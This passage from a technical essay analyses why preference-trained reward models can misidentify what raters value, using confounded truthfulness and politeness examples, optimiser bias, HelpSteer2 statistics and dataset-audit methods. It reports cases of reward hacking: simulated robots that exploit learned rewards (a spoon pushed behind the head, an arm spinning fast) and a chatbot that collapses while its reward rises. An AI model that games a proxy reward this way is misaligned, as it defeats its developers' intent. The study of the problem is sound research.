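Even a very small penalty moves the weights to this point (or very slightly below it, since the penalty also shrinks w·d a little). The resulting reward model scores the blunt truth above the polite falsehood, 1.6 to 0.8. Its exchange rate of 2 reflects only that truthfulness varied twice as much as politeness in the pairs, so it is not a finding about raters.

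Now suppose the developer scores politeness from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, while the answers, the raters and their choices stay the same. The direction d becomes (1, 1), and the penalty leads to weights of (1, 1). A fully polite answer now has 2 units of politeness, so the weights in the old units are (1, 2), and the reward model scores the polite falsehood higher, by 2 to 1. In general, stretching the politeness scale by a factor of k gives an exchange rate of 2/k² in the old units, so the polite falsehood scores higher once k passes about 1.41.

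*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, calls this dependence on scale an obvious problem with ridge. The usual response is to standardise, which means rescaling the qualities so that they all vary equally in the data. In the example, this stretches politeness by a factor of 2 relative to truthfulness, so it also leads to (1, 2). Standardising at least follows a fixed rule, but there is no reason to think the rule matches what raters want.

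Changing the penalty also changes the weights. The lasso, which penalises |w_t| + |w_p|, gives (2, 0), with no weight on politeness. If the politeness scale is three times as long, the lasso gives (0, 4) in the old units, with no weight on truthfulness.

The effect also appears in real data. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, fitted lasso models to four public datasets, rescaling the features either by their standard deviation or by their largest value. In one dataset, the five features with the largest weights under the first method all got a weight of zero under the second. Larsson and Wallin also showed that the weight on a yes-or-no feature can depend on how common the feature is. That matters if a developer marks answers as true or false but scores politeness on a continuous scale.

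Feature scaling can distort the weights even when the qualities vary separately, and Larsson and Wallin's mathematical analysis assumes uncorrelated features. But if the qualities do vary separately, a fixed penalty matters less as the data grow. When all the comparisons lie along a single line, the penalty's effect on the exchange rate between truthfulness and politeness does not shrink with more data, because the comparisons provide no evidence against it.

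Without a penalty, the result depends on where training starts. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which for these pairs always lies along d. Starting from (0, 0), the weights end at (1.6, 0.8), the same as with ridge. Starting from (0, 1), they end at (1.2, 1.6), which favours the polite falsehood. He, Tsai and Ward (2022) show in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* that if the data in a linear regression vary only in some directions, the weights in the other directions keep their initial values. They prove a similar result for neural networks, whose behaviour away from the data depends on the initial values of parameters that training never changes.

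The training algorithm also affects the learned weights. Adam, which is widely used for neural networks, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. In the example, the gradient for politeness is always half the gradient for truthfulness. Dividing by size removes that difference, so the two weights grow equally from zero and end at about (1.33, 1.33), and the blunt truth and the polite falsehood receive equal scores.

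Researchers have proved more general versions of this for data in which some set of weights predicts every choice correctly. The weights then grow without limit, but their ratio converges. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) identifies the ratio that gradient descent reaches, and *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) shows that Adam reaches a different one. For d = (1, 0.5), these results imply an exchange rate of 2 for gradient descent and 1 for Adam. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), Adam eventually reaches the same ratio as gradient descent if a small constant in the algorithm stays fixed, but reaches its own ratio without that constant. The constant can therefore change the learned exchange rate between truthfulness and politeness, which few developers would expect.

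A real reward model starts from a pretrained language model, so it already has biases before it is trained on comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom.

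Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both base models, with identical comparisons and settings. The gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. With about 77,000 comparisons, it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and in a further test with a third base model, Qwen, a gap remained even then. More data helped, so these comparisons, unlike comparisons along a single line, must have carried some information about the values in question. But the experiment shows that the starting model can determine what the comparisons leave open, and that it does so in a consistent direction.

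A Bayesian developer would replace the penalty with a prior, a statement of which weights seem plausible before seeing any choices. A prior is explicit, but Shen and colleagues prove that once the part of the weights that the comparisons measure is known, the remaining uncertainty is exactly what it was under the prior. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, reaches a similar conclusion about raters who overlook differences between answers. Many explanations fit their choices equally well, and neither a prior, a larger reward model nor more comparisons of the same kind can identify the right one.

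### Answers along a curve

Real answers are unlikely to differ along a perfectly straight line. Suppose instead that they all lie on the quarter circle t² + p² = 1, which runs from the blunt truth at (1, 0) to the polite falsehood at (0, 1). A writer on this curve can gain politeness only by giving up some truthfulness, but the price varies. Two of the possible pairs are:

- (1, 0) against (0.8, 0.6), with difference vector (0.2, −0.6)
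- (0.6, 0.8) against (0, 1), with difference vector (0.6, −0.2)

These vectors point in different directions, so they give two separate equations. A rater with weights (2, 1) has a score gap of −0.2 on the first pair and 1 on the second, and picks the more truthful answer 45% and 73% of the time. Working backwards, the developer has

0.2·w_t − 0.6·w_p = −0.2
0.6·w_t − 0.2·w_p = 1

and the only solution is (2, 1). So a bend in the line makes the weights identifiable, provided that the score really is a weighted sum.

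A reward model is a neural network and doesn't have to compute a weighted sum. It could equally well learn

r = 2t + p + c·(t² + p² − 1)

for any number c. On the curve, the last bracket is zero, so every value of c gives the same scores and fits the choices equally well. Away from the curve, the scores can be anything.

| Answer | On the curve? | c = 0 | c = 5 | c = −2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite truth (1, 1) | No | 3 | 8 | 0.5 |
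| Blunt truth (1, 0) | Yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Polite falsehood (0, 1) | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rude falsehood (0, 0) | No | 0 | −5 | 2.5 |

With c = −2.5, the reward model ranks the rude falsehood first and the polite truth last, even though it predicts the raters' choices on the curve perfectly. On a straight line, assuming that both weights are positive kept the polite truth from ranking below the other answers, but a flexible reward model does not guarantee this. The data fail the overlap condition because they contain no polite truths or rude falsehoods, and the weighted-sum assumption had compensated for those missing answers.

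Statisticians call this problem concurvity. The better-known linear version is multicollinearity, in which two variables are so strongly correlated that a linear model can't separate their effects. With concurvity, a curved function of one variable can stand in for a curved function of another, as t² can stand in for 1 − p² here. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) points out that any combination of such functions that equals zero on the data can be added to a solution without changing the fit. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) traces the concern to work by Buja and colleagues in 1989.

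Existing methods either drop redundant variables or penalise correlations between the functions that the model learns, which can make a model easier to interpret. But dropping politeness from the straight-line example would produce the weights (2, 0), which the choices don't support any more than (0, 4).

### Why held-out accuracy hides the problem

Developers usually judge a reward model by its held-out accuracy, which is how often it predicts the winner in comparisons not used for training. If those comparisons come from the same source as the training data, they lie on the same line. Reward models with weights (2, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 4) then predict the same winner in every pair. They all score 88% on pairs with s = 1, and no model could do better, because the other 12% is due to the rater's inconsistency.

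The differences appear when the developer uses the reward model to train a chatbot. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the known ideal result of reinforcement learning with the usual penalty, of strength β. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(score/β). Suppose that before this training, a chatbot always gave either the blunt truth or the polite falsehood about a business plan, with equal probability.

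| Weights | Held-out accuracy | Blunt truths after training, β = 1 | Blunt truths after training, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 88% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| (1, 2) | 88% | 27% | 2% |
| (0, 4) | 88% | 2% | under 0.1% |

The chatbots end up further apart the harder the developer optimises. Every chatbot's reward rises during training, so the training curves don't reveal the problem either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* describes a similar case with two possible outputs, where the reward looks predictive on the training data but optimising for it makes acceptable outputs rarer.

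The ambiguity would be harmless if the chatbot only chose between answers that differ along d, because all three sets of weights rank those answers the same way. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes a comparable point about partly random rewards. The data may not determine their exact distribution, but most uses need only the average. The ambiguity can matter in reinforcement learning, because its purpose is to find answers better than the ones in the data, and those are likely to lie off the line.

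### Robots that learned the wrong reward

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is an early systematic study of this failure in simulated robots. The three tasks were moving an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which the researchers used to generate the choices between recorded movements. For each task, they trained a small neural network to learn the reward from 52,326 comparisons, trained a robot to maximise the learned reward, and compared it with a robot trained on the true one.

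| Task | Held-out accuracy of learned reward | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing robot higher than the successful one, so the failing robots were doing what the learned reward encouraged, rather than failing because of a poor training run.

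The feeding robot most closely resembles the curve example. The learned reward relied on the signed distance between the spoon and the mouth, which keeps falling below zero as the spoon moves past the mouth. The true reward depended on the absolute distance. The two distances are equal as long as the spoon stays in front of the face, as it did in most of the recorded movements. The robot learned to bring the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

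The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. Its reward model received distractor features, such as joint angles and speeds, that had no effect on the true reward. Speed was slightly correlated with success in the training data, so the model gave it a small positive weight, and spinning pushed the speed far beyond anything in that data. Removing the distractors improved performance drastically, but it didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading feature was distance, which the reward model needed.

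Tien and colleagues tried several other changes:

- Larger reward models did not reliably produce better robots.
- Adding noise to the choices made the robots much worse but left held-out accuracy high. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% that had seen less data.
- When the feeding model could not observe the food, success fell from 97% to 4%. A robot trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food.
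- Penalising the robot for leaving the situations in the training data made its performance worse, because the robot found ways to exploit the penalty as well.

These experiments don't isolate the single-line problem. Most of the correlations were partial, and removing the distractors from the reaching task raised held-out accuracy slightly, so the data contained some evidence against relying on them. A distractor is also a spurious cue that should get no weight, whereas politeness should get some. In both cases, though, a reward model can predict nearly every held-out choice and still be badly wrong about behaviour that the comparisons didn't cover.

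*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of full confounding. A user wants a robot to pick up a box large enough to hold toys, and every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one. A reward model can fit all the choices using only colour, and may then score a small red box above a large blue one. Hwang and colleagues add the user's stated reason to each comparison, which supplies information missing from the choice. In their tests, this raised accuracy by a factor of up to 1.5 when the correlations changed.

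### The same pattern in language models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for this problem in reward models for text. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models on the same data, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs that differed only in random seed. The models' held-out accuracies were almost equal, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time, on both summaries and chatbot replies. The disagreement grew as reinforcement learning went on.

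Averaging several reward models helped, especially when they came from different pretraining runs, but it didn't solve the problem because all the models shared some errors. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual consistency, and too long when it was for general quality. The straight-line example shows why averaging has limits. If a ridge penalty moves every model to (1.6, 0.8), their average is also (1.6, 0.8), and their agreement is no evidence that the weights are right.

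In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. The models' accuracies were within one percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues then used each model to train the same chatbot. With one model, the chatbot kept improving, but with the other, its performance collapsed even though its reward kept rising.

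The reward model behind the collapse picked the right answer for the wrong reason more often than the other model did. In one illustration, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly, and the reward model chooses the kinder, better reply because it has bullet points. Among its correct choices on the three benchmarks, 59%, 37% and 62% came with reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40%, 20% and 37% for the other model. Another language model wrote or compiled the reference explanations and judged the match, and a model's written reasons may not be what drives its choices. Still, the reward model with more mismatches was also the one behind the collapse, which accuracy alone did not predict.

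Other results suggest that larger reward models can help, contrary to what Tien and colleagues found with small networks. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a chatbot trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score partly by writing longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept answer lengths much more stable. But in the same report, reward models that scored higher on RewardBench, a standard test, didn't necessarily produce better chatbots.

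Accuracy can be informative if developers measure it on the right pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that benchmarks may mislead when their answers differ from those the chatbot writes during training. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train chatbots and checked which benchmark predicted the results. Accuracy on one benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the chatbots' quality, while accuracy on another explained more than 60%. A useful test for truthfulness and politeness would have to include blunt truths paired with polite falsehoods.

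## How much data partial confounding costs

In real datasets, truthfulness and politeness are rarely perfectly correlated. The data usually include a few blunt truths and polite falsehoods, and with unlimited data of that kind, developers could learn how much people value truthfulness relative to politeness. But developers pay for every comparison, so they need to know how many are enough.

### What each comparison adds

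Statisticians measure how much a dataset can reveal about a model's weights by its Fisher information. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the formula for a Bradley–Terry model whose score is a weighted sum:

I = Σ P(1 − P) · d dᵀ

The sum runs over the comparisons, d is the difference vector, and P is the chance that the first answer wins. The outer product d dᵀ is a grid of the products of every two entries of d, and it records the direction in which the answers differed. The factor P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when either answer is equally likely to win, and falls to 0.0475 when one answer wins 95% of the time, so comparisons with predictable outcomes add little information. With enough data, the inverse of I is approximately the covariance matrix of the fitted weights, which gives their margins of error.

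Suppose the rater with weights (2, 1) makes 1,000 comparisons about the business plan. In 950 of them, a polite truth faces a rude falsehood, and in the other 50, a blunt truth faces a polite falsehood. The first kind of pair provides 950 × 0.045, or about 43, units of information about w_t + w_p. The opposed pairs provide 50 × 0.197, or about 10, units about w_t − w_p. A standard error is one over the square root of the information, so the 95% margins are:

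- w_t + w_p = 3 ± 0.30
- w_t − w_p = 1 ± 0.63

The developer therefore estimates the sum of the two weights precisely but not the difference between them, and the exchange rate depends on the difference. Even if the developer knew that the sum was exactly 3, the exchange rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.4. Halving the margin of error on the difference would take 3,000 more comparisons with the same mix of pairs, or only 150 more if all of them were opposed pairs.

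*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves a general result of this kind. The error in the fitted weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, but only if errors in each direction count in proportion to how much the compared answers vary along it. The guarantee is therefore weak for directions in which the answers hardly vary. The paper also constructs cases, for datasets of any size, where always choosing the answer with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 points of true score on average. Lowering the scores of answers that the data cover poorly avoids this loss under certain conditions. This limits the harm from not knowing the exchange rate, but doesn't help to estimate the rate.

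### The variance inflation factor

For a more general formula, rescale both qualities so that their differences have a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between the differences. Suppose also that P(1 − P) has about the same value, k, in every comparison. After n comparisons, the information matrix is nk times a matrix with rows (1, ρ) and (ρ, 1). Inverting it gives

variance of fitted w_t ≈ 1 / (nk(1 − ρ²))

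and the same for w_p. With uncorrelated qualities the variance would be 1/(nk), so correlation multiplies it by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

which is the variance inflation factor. The same matrix gives a variance of 2/(nk(1 + ρ)) for the sum of the weights and 2/(nk(1 − ρ)) for the contrast. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the contrast is 19 times that of the sum.

A developer has to randomize the order of the answers within each pair before calculating ρ. If the more truthful answer always comes first and every difference vector is (1, 1), the differences don't vary, so the usual correlation is undefined even though the qualities are fully confounded.

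*A Simple Method of Sample Size Calculation for Linear and Logistic Regression* (Hsieh, Bloch and Larsen, 1998) recommends the factor as an approximation for logistic regression. It applies here because a Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum is a logistic regression on the difference vectors. The required sample grows by the same factor as the variance. In one of the paper's examples, a one-standard-deviation increase in a variable raises the chance of an outcome from 50% to 60%, which corresponds to a weight of 0.405. Detecting that effect 95% of the time at the 5% significance level takes 317 observations. The table applies this figure to comparisons, and its last column gives the number of comparisons needed to detect that one weight is 0.405 larger than the other. The shares of opposed pairs assume normally distributed differences.

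| Correlation of differences | Opposed pairs | Variance inflation factor | Comparisons to detect one weight | Comparisons to detect which weight is larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 320 | 630 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.3 | 420 | 1,300 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 5.3 | 1,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.943 | 11% | 9.0 | 2,900 | 11,000 |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 50 | 16,000 | 63,000 |

Moderate correlation requires little extra data, and the amount needed rises steeply only when the correlation is near 1. The last column grows faster than the factor because it depends on the contrast, whose variance grows as 1/(1 − ρ). As the correlation rises, opposed pairs become rarer and the differences within them get smaller.

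With more than two qualities, ρ² becomes the share of the variation in one quality that the others together can predict. Twenty-nine qualities can therefore be badly confounded even if no two are strongly correlated. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) applies the factor to overlapping ratings of empathy, with the conventional thresholds of 4 for moderate redundancy and 10 for high. For two qualities, these thresholds correspond to correlations of 0.87 and 0.95.

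The factor can be quite inaccurate when preferences are strong. The business-plan dataset above has a correlation of 0.9, so the formula predicts an inflation of 5.3, but the exact figure is 2.3. This rater nearly always prefers a polite truth to a rude falsehood, so a pair offering that choice provides less than a quarter as much information as an opposed pair. A few opposed pairs therefore help more than the formula implies.

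Inattentive raters increase the number of comparisons needed. Xing shows that if a rater's choices reflect only a fraction β of the score gap, the maximum information one comparison can give about the gap is multiplied by β². At β = 1/2, a developer needs about four times as many comparisons. If the two qualities also have a correlation of 0.943, the developer needs about 36 times as many as with attentive raters and uncorrelated qualities.

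### A documented case: HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a public dataset from NVIDIA, shows how strong such correlations can be. About 1,000 people scored answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The final version has 10,681 prompts with two answers each. Politeness isn't among the scores, but correctness is close to truthfulness.

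Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.943, up from 0.853 in the dataset's predecessor, described in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). The team thinks the correlation rose because newer chatbots almost always write coherently, so helpfulness depends more on factual accuracy.

In the older dataset, correlated qualities also explained much of the same variation in helpfulness. The other four scores together explained 73.0% of it. Correctness alone explained 0.8525², or 72.7%, so the other three added only about 0.3 percentage points, even though coherence on its own had a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness.

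The correlation of 0.943 in HelpSteer2 is between the two scores across single answers, but the variance inflation factor depends on the correlation between the differences in those scores within each pair. The correlation between differences may be lower, because a hard prompt may lower both scores for both answers, which raises the correlation across answers but cancels out of the differences. If the differences were also correlated at 0.943, the dataset's 10,681 pairs would estimate either weight only about as precisely as 1,200 uncorrelated pairs.

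Suppose the prompt accounts for half the variation in each score. If the parts due to the prompt are perfectly correlated, the differences have a correlation of 0.886 and the factor is 4.7. If those parts have a correlation of only 0.9, the differences have a correlation of 0.986 and the factor is 36. Anyone can calculate the actual correlation between the differences, since the dataset is public and includes both answers to each prompt. That calculation wouldn't show whether raters create some of the correlation, for instance by marking unhelpful answers as incorrect.

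Wang, Dong and colleagues trained two reward models, with 340 billion and 70 billion parameters, to predict all five scores. They then searched for the weighted sum of the predictions that did best on RewardBench.

| Quality | Weight, 340B model | Weight, 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | −0.40 |

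One unit of correctness is worth about 2.5 units of helpfulness in the larger model and 1.2 in the smaller one. For the larger model, restricting the weights to whole numbers lowered the benchmark score by only 0.2%, and using helpfulness alone lowered it by only 1.0%. The drops would be this small if the two qualities nearly always favoured the same answer.

However, the search chose the weights to match RewardBench's verdicts rather than the choices of HelpSteer2's raters, so the weights don't estimate what raters value. Some of those verdicts came from the language model GPT-4. The two models may also predict the five scores with different errors, which would change the best weights even if everyone's values stayed the same.

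The follow-up paper *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons of the same pairs of answers. It found a correlation of 0.90 between raters' preferences and the difference in helpfulness scores. The helpfulness score therefore nearly duplicates the preference, and a model that includes it will attribute some of the effect of correctness to helpfulness. On a newer base model, a reward model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0% on RewardBench, compared with 92.4% for one trained on all five scores, reversing the small difference found earlier.

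The team left out the 22% of pairs in which the raters' average preference rounded to zero, because unclear preferences could add noise to training. That may well be right for a reward model that only has to rank answers. But close choices are the most informative for estimating an exchange rate, and in some of the discarded pairs, the more correct answer may have been worse in some other way.

The *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset (2025) includes raters' written reasons. Words related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", appear in 49% of these reasons, and words related to helpfulness in 17%. For science and mathematics prompts, the correctness share is 62%. These counts suggest that correctness matters more for some tasks than for others, but a rater who mentions it often may still accept less of it for a small gain in another quality.

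### Errors that more data does not remove

A developer could solve the problem described so far by paying for more comparisons. Collecting 100 times as many shrinks the margin of error to a tenth. But this margin covers only random sampling error. If the model of how people choose is wrong, or the quality scores are, more comparisons will narrow the margin around the wrong exchange rate.

**Noisy choices** distort the exchange rate unless the noise shrinks every score gap in the same proportion, as a higher temperature would. Suppose the rater with weights (2, 1) picks at random 10% of the time, and the developer fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The estimated exchange rate is 1.9 instead of 2 with unlimited one-quality pairs, and 2.3 with the two kinds of pair from the business-plan dataset. Random picks limit how lopsided the choices can get, so they shrink large gaps more than small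 ones. The direction of the error therefore depends on which pairs have the large gaps.

Ties cause a similar problem. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) shows that a Bradley–Terry model underestimates how strong preferences are if raters sometimes see no difference between two answers and have to pick one anyway. The effect on the exchange rate can be small. Under the paper's formula, if a rater has an exchange rate of 2 and sees no difference between equally good answers half the time, the estimate from one-quality pairs would be 2.1.

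**Mismeasured qualities** can do far more harm. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and the link between them disappears when an analyst controls for the recorded temperature. When the analyst controls for people's rough impressions of the heat instead, much of the link remains, and ice-cream sales appeared to predict deaths in 92% of 10,000 repetitions. The impressions capture only part of the effect of heat, so the rest looks like an effect of ice cream.

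Truthfulness is often harder to score than politeness, because a fact-checker has to know the answer while tone is visible on the page. Let λ be the reliability of the truthfulness differences, meaning the share of their measured variation that is real, and suppose the politeness scores are perfect. If choices are close enough to even that the logistic curve is nearly straight, the estimates approach

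w_t × (1 − ρ²) / (1/λ − ρ²) for truthfulness

w_p + w_t × ρ(1/λ − 1) / (1/λ − ρ²) for politeness

Here is what happens with λ = 0.8 and a true exchange rate of 2.

| Correlation of differences | Share of truthfulness weight that remains | Estimated exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 43% | 0.43 |
| 0.943 | 31% | 0.27 |

At a correlation of 0.9, a developer would conclude that raters care more than twice as much about politeness as about truthfulness, when the reverse is true. A reliability of 0.8 isn't unusually poor. Agreement between HelpSteer2's raters on correctness, a related measure, was 0.47 at first and reached 0.79 only after the team improved its instructions and filtered the ratings heavily. Averaging several raters' scores reduces only the errors that the raters don't share.

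Westfall and Yarkoni show that, other things equal, the chance of wrongly concluding that a variable has an effect of its own rises with the sample size, and approaches 100% in some cases. The simulations in *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* show the same pattern when confounding is strong. A rater who cared only about truthfulness could therefore appear to care about politeness too, even after allowing for the margin of error.

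**Omitted qualities** also bias the estimated weights of the scored qualities they correlate with. Suppose raters give detail a weight of 1, truthfulness 2 and politeness 1, but the developer scores only truthfulness and politeness. If detail has a correlation of 0.6 with truthfulness, and politeness is uncorrelated with both, the estimated weight on truthfulness is about 2.6, so the exchange rate comes out 30% too high. An omitted quality that is unrelated to the others mostly adds noise. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) reports simulations of a similar mistake, in which a model estimates competitors' strengths without information such as who had home advantage. The error did not fall even when the number of competitors became very large.

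No developer can list everything people want in an answer. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) studied choices that depended on how well an answer suited a particular user, and found that HelpSteer2's five qualities captured little of that fit. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that omitting any quality that affects the score will bias the results.

The same bias can hide a quality that raters value. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) counted markers of politeness in HH-RLHF and found a correlation of −0.007 with which answer raters chose. Counting markers is a crude way to measure politeness, but even a perfect measure could show almost no correlation when raters value politeness. If they give truthfulness twice the weight of politeness and the two qualities have a correlation of −0.5, the more polite answer is usually less truthful, and the two effects cancel, so politeness alone doesn't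 predict which answer raters choose.

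## Finding out what existing comparisons can measure, and correcting them afterwards

Before fitting any weights, a developer who already has a set of comparisons can check which weights those comparisons could reveal. The check requires the answers but not the raters' choices between them, so the developer can run it before paying raters.

### Auditing a dataset for known qualities

Someone first scores both answers in every pair for truthfulness and politeness, preferably without knowing which answer won. Averaging the outer products of the difference vectors then gives a matrix:

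M = (1/n) Σ d dᵀ

The spread of the differences along any unit vector u is uᵀMu. The eigenvectors of M include the directions of widest and narrowest spread, and each eigenvalue is the spread along its eigenvector. If an eigenvalue is zero, the choices contain no information about the weights in that direction.

Of the 1,000 comparisons about the business plan, 950 pair a polite truth with a rude falsehood and 50 pair a blunt truth with a polite falsehood. For these comparisons, M has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Its eigenvalues give the spread, which is 1.9 in the direction where both qualities rise together and 0.1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. A developer who looked at each quality separately would notice nothing wrong, because truthfulness and politeness both differ in every pair. The eigenvalues also reveal confounding among many qualities even when no two of them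 are strongly correlated.

The developer should also count the opposed pairs for each type of prompt and read some of them, because scoring errors create false ones. Suppose the true differences in truthfulness and politeness are perfectly correlated, but independent errors make up a fifth of the variance in each set of measured differences. The measured correlation is then 0.8, and if the differences are normally distributed, about 20% of the pairs look opposed even though none are.

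Reading the answers also shows how good they are, which difference vectors leave out. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 4,200 of the answers that raters had chosen as more harmless in HH-RLHF. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the chatbot refused a harmful request or explained the problem with it. Another 44.5% were harmless because the chatbot failed, for instance by writing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and raters had chosen them only because the alternative was worse. We can therefore learn much more from these choices about how raters rank bad answers than about how they would rank a good refusal. Similarly, a dataset that compared large falsehoods with small ones would teach us much less about how raters would rank a truthful answer.

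### Finding differences that nobody listed

An audit of this kind covers only the qualities that the developer thought to score. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, built a method that finds differences between answers without a list of qualities to look for. They call a preference measurable if the two answers in a pair differ in the relevant way often enough that raters' choices could reveal it. If both answers in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, the choices can't show which kind raters prefer. They call a preference expressed if the difference predicts which answer raters choose.

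The method first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. It then trains a sparse autoencoder on these differences, without using people's choices between the answers. This small network learns to rebuild each difference from a few of 32 features, four on average. Using so few makes each feature more likely to represent one recognisable kind of difference. A feature's sign shows which answer has more of it.

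Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the answers differ, for example "uses emojis". A second model uses that description to judge 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with its values.

The last step brings in the choices, through a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A beats B) = σ(α + β·z + γ·Δlength)

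Here z is the feature's value, Δlength is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. Including length keeps a feature from getting credit just because it tends to come with longer answers.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, Reddit upvotes, and votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site where visitors compare answers from different chatbots. Two others, PRISM and Community Alignment, contain conversations about people's values. The table gives some of the expressed preferences, as changes in predicted win rate with length held fixed.

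| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically and omits critique | +12 |
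| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The researchers used the features together to predict raters' choices, to see how much of raters' behaviour the features capture. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a predictor scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. Across five of the datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and an ordinary reward model averaged 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They came close to the reward model on LMArena (0.700 against 0.716) but not on HH-RLHF (0.587 against 0.789).

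The features also resemble the reasons people give. In Community Alignment, some raters explained their choices, and 60% of those explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

### Why PRISM and Community Alignment measure different things

Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start a conversation about values with a chatbot, but the autoencoder found quite different features in the two datasets. In PRISM, the answers differ mainly in tone, style and whether the chatbot engages at all. When a user raises abortion, for example, one answer gives substantive information and another declines to discuss it. In Community Alignment, the style is more consistent and the answers differ in content, such as whether they bring up social justice or recommend practical steps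 over a change of mindset.

Movva and colleagues think the reason is how each project produced its answers. PRISM sampled them independently from 21 language models, with a setting that makes output more random. Community Alignment asked one model to write four answers reflecting diverse values. The explanation is plausible, but this wasn't a controlled experiment, and the projects differed in other ways too. A developer who wants to know how much people value a courteous tone would probably learn more from PRISM, even if Community Alignment had many times more comparisons.

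### What the audit leaves out

Movva and colleagues warn that the effects they report are correlations and may not be causal. Each regression includes only one feature and length, so a feature's estimated effect can include the effects of other qualities that occur with it. When they put each dataset's ten strongest features into a joint regression, 47 of the 50 features across the five datasets remained significant. So most of the features don't just duplicate one another, but qualities left out of the regression can still distort the estimated size of their effects.

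The sustainability result shows that a coefficient can mislead. Raters were probably objecting to irrelevance, since the losing answers mentioned sustainability when users had asked about outfits for a formal event or how to build a website. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because about three-quarters of Community Alignment's raters describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. However, a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

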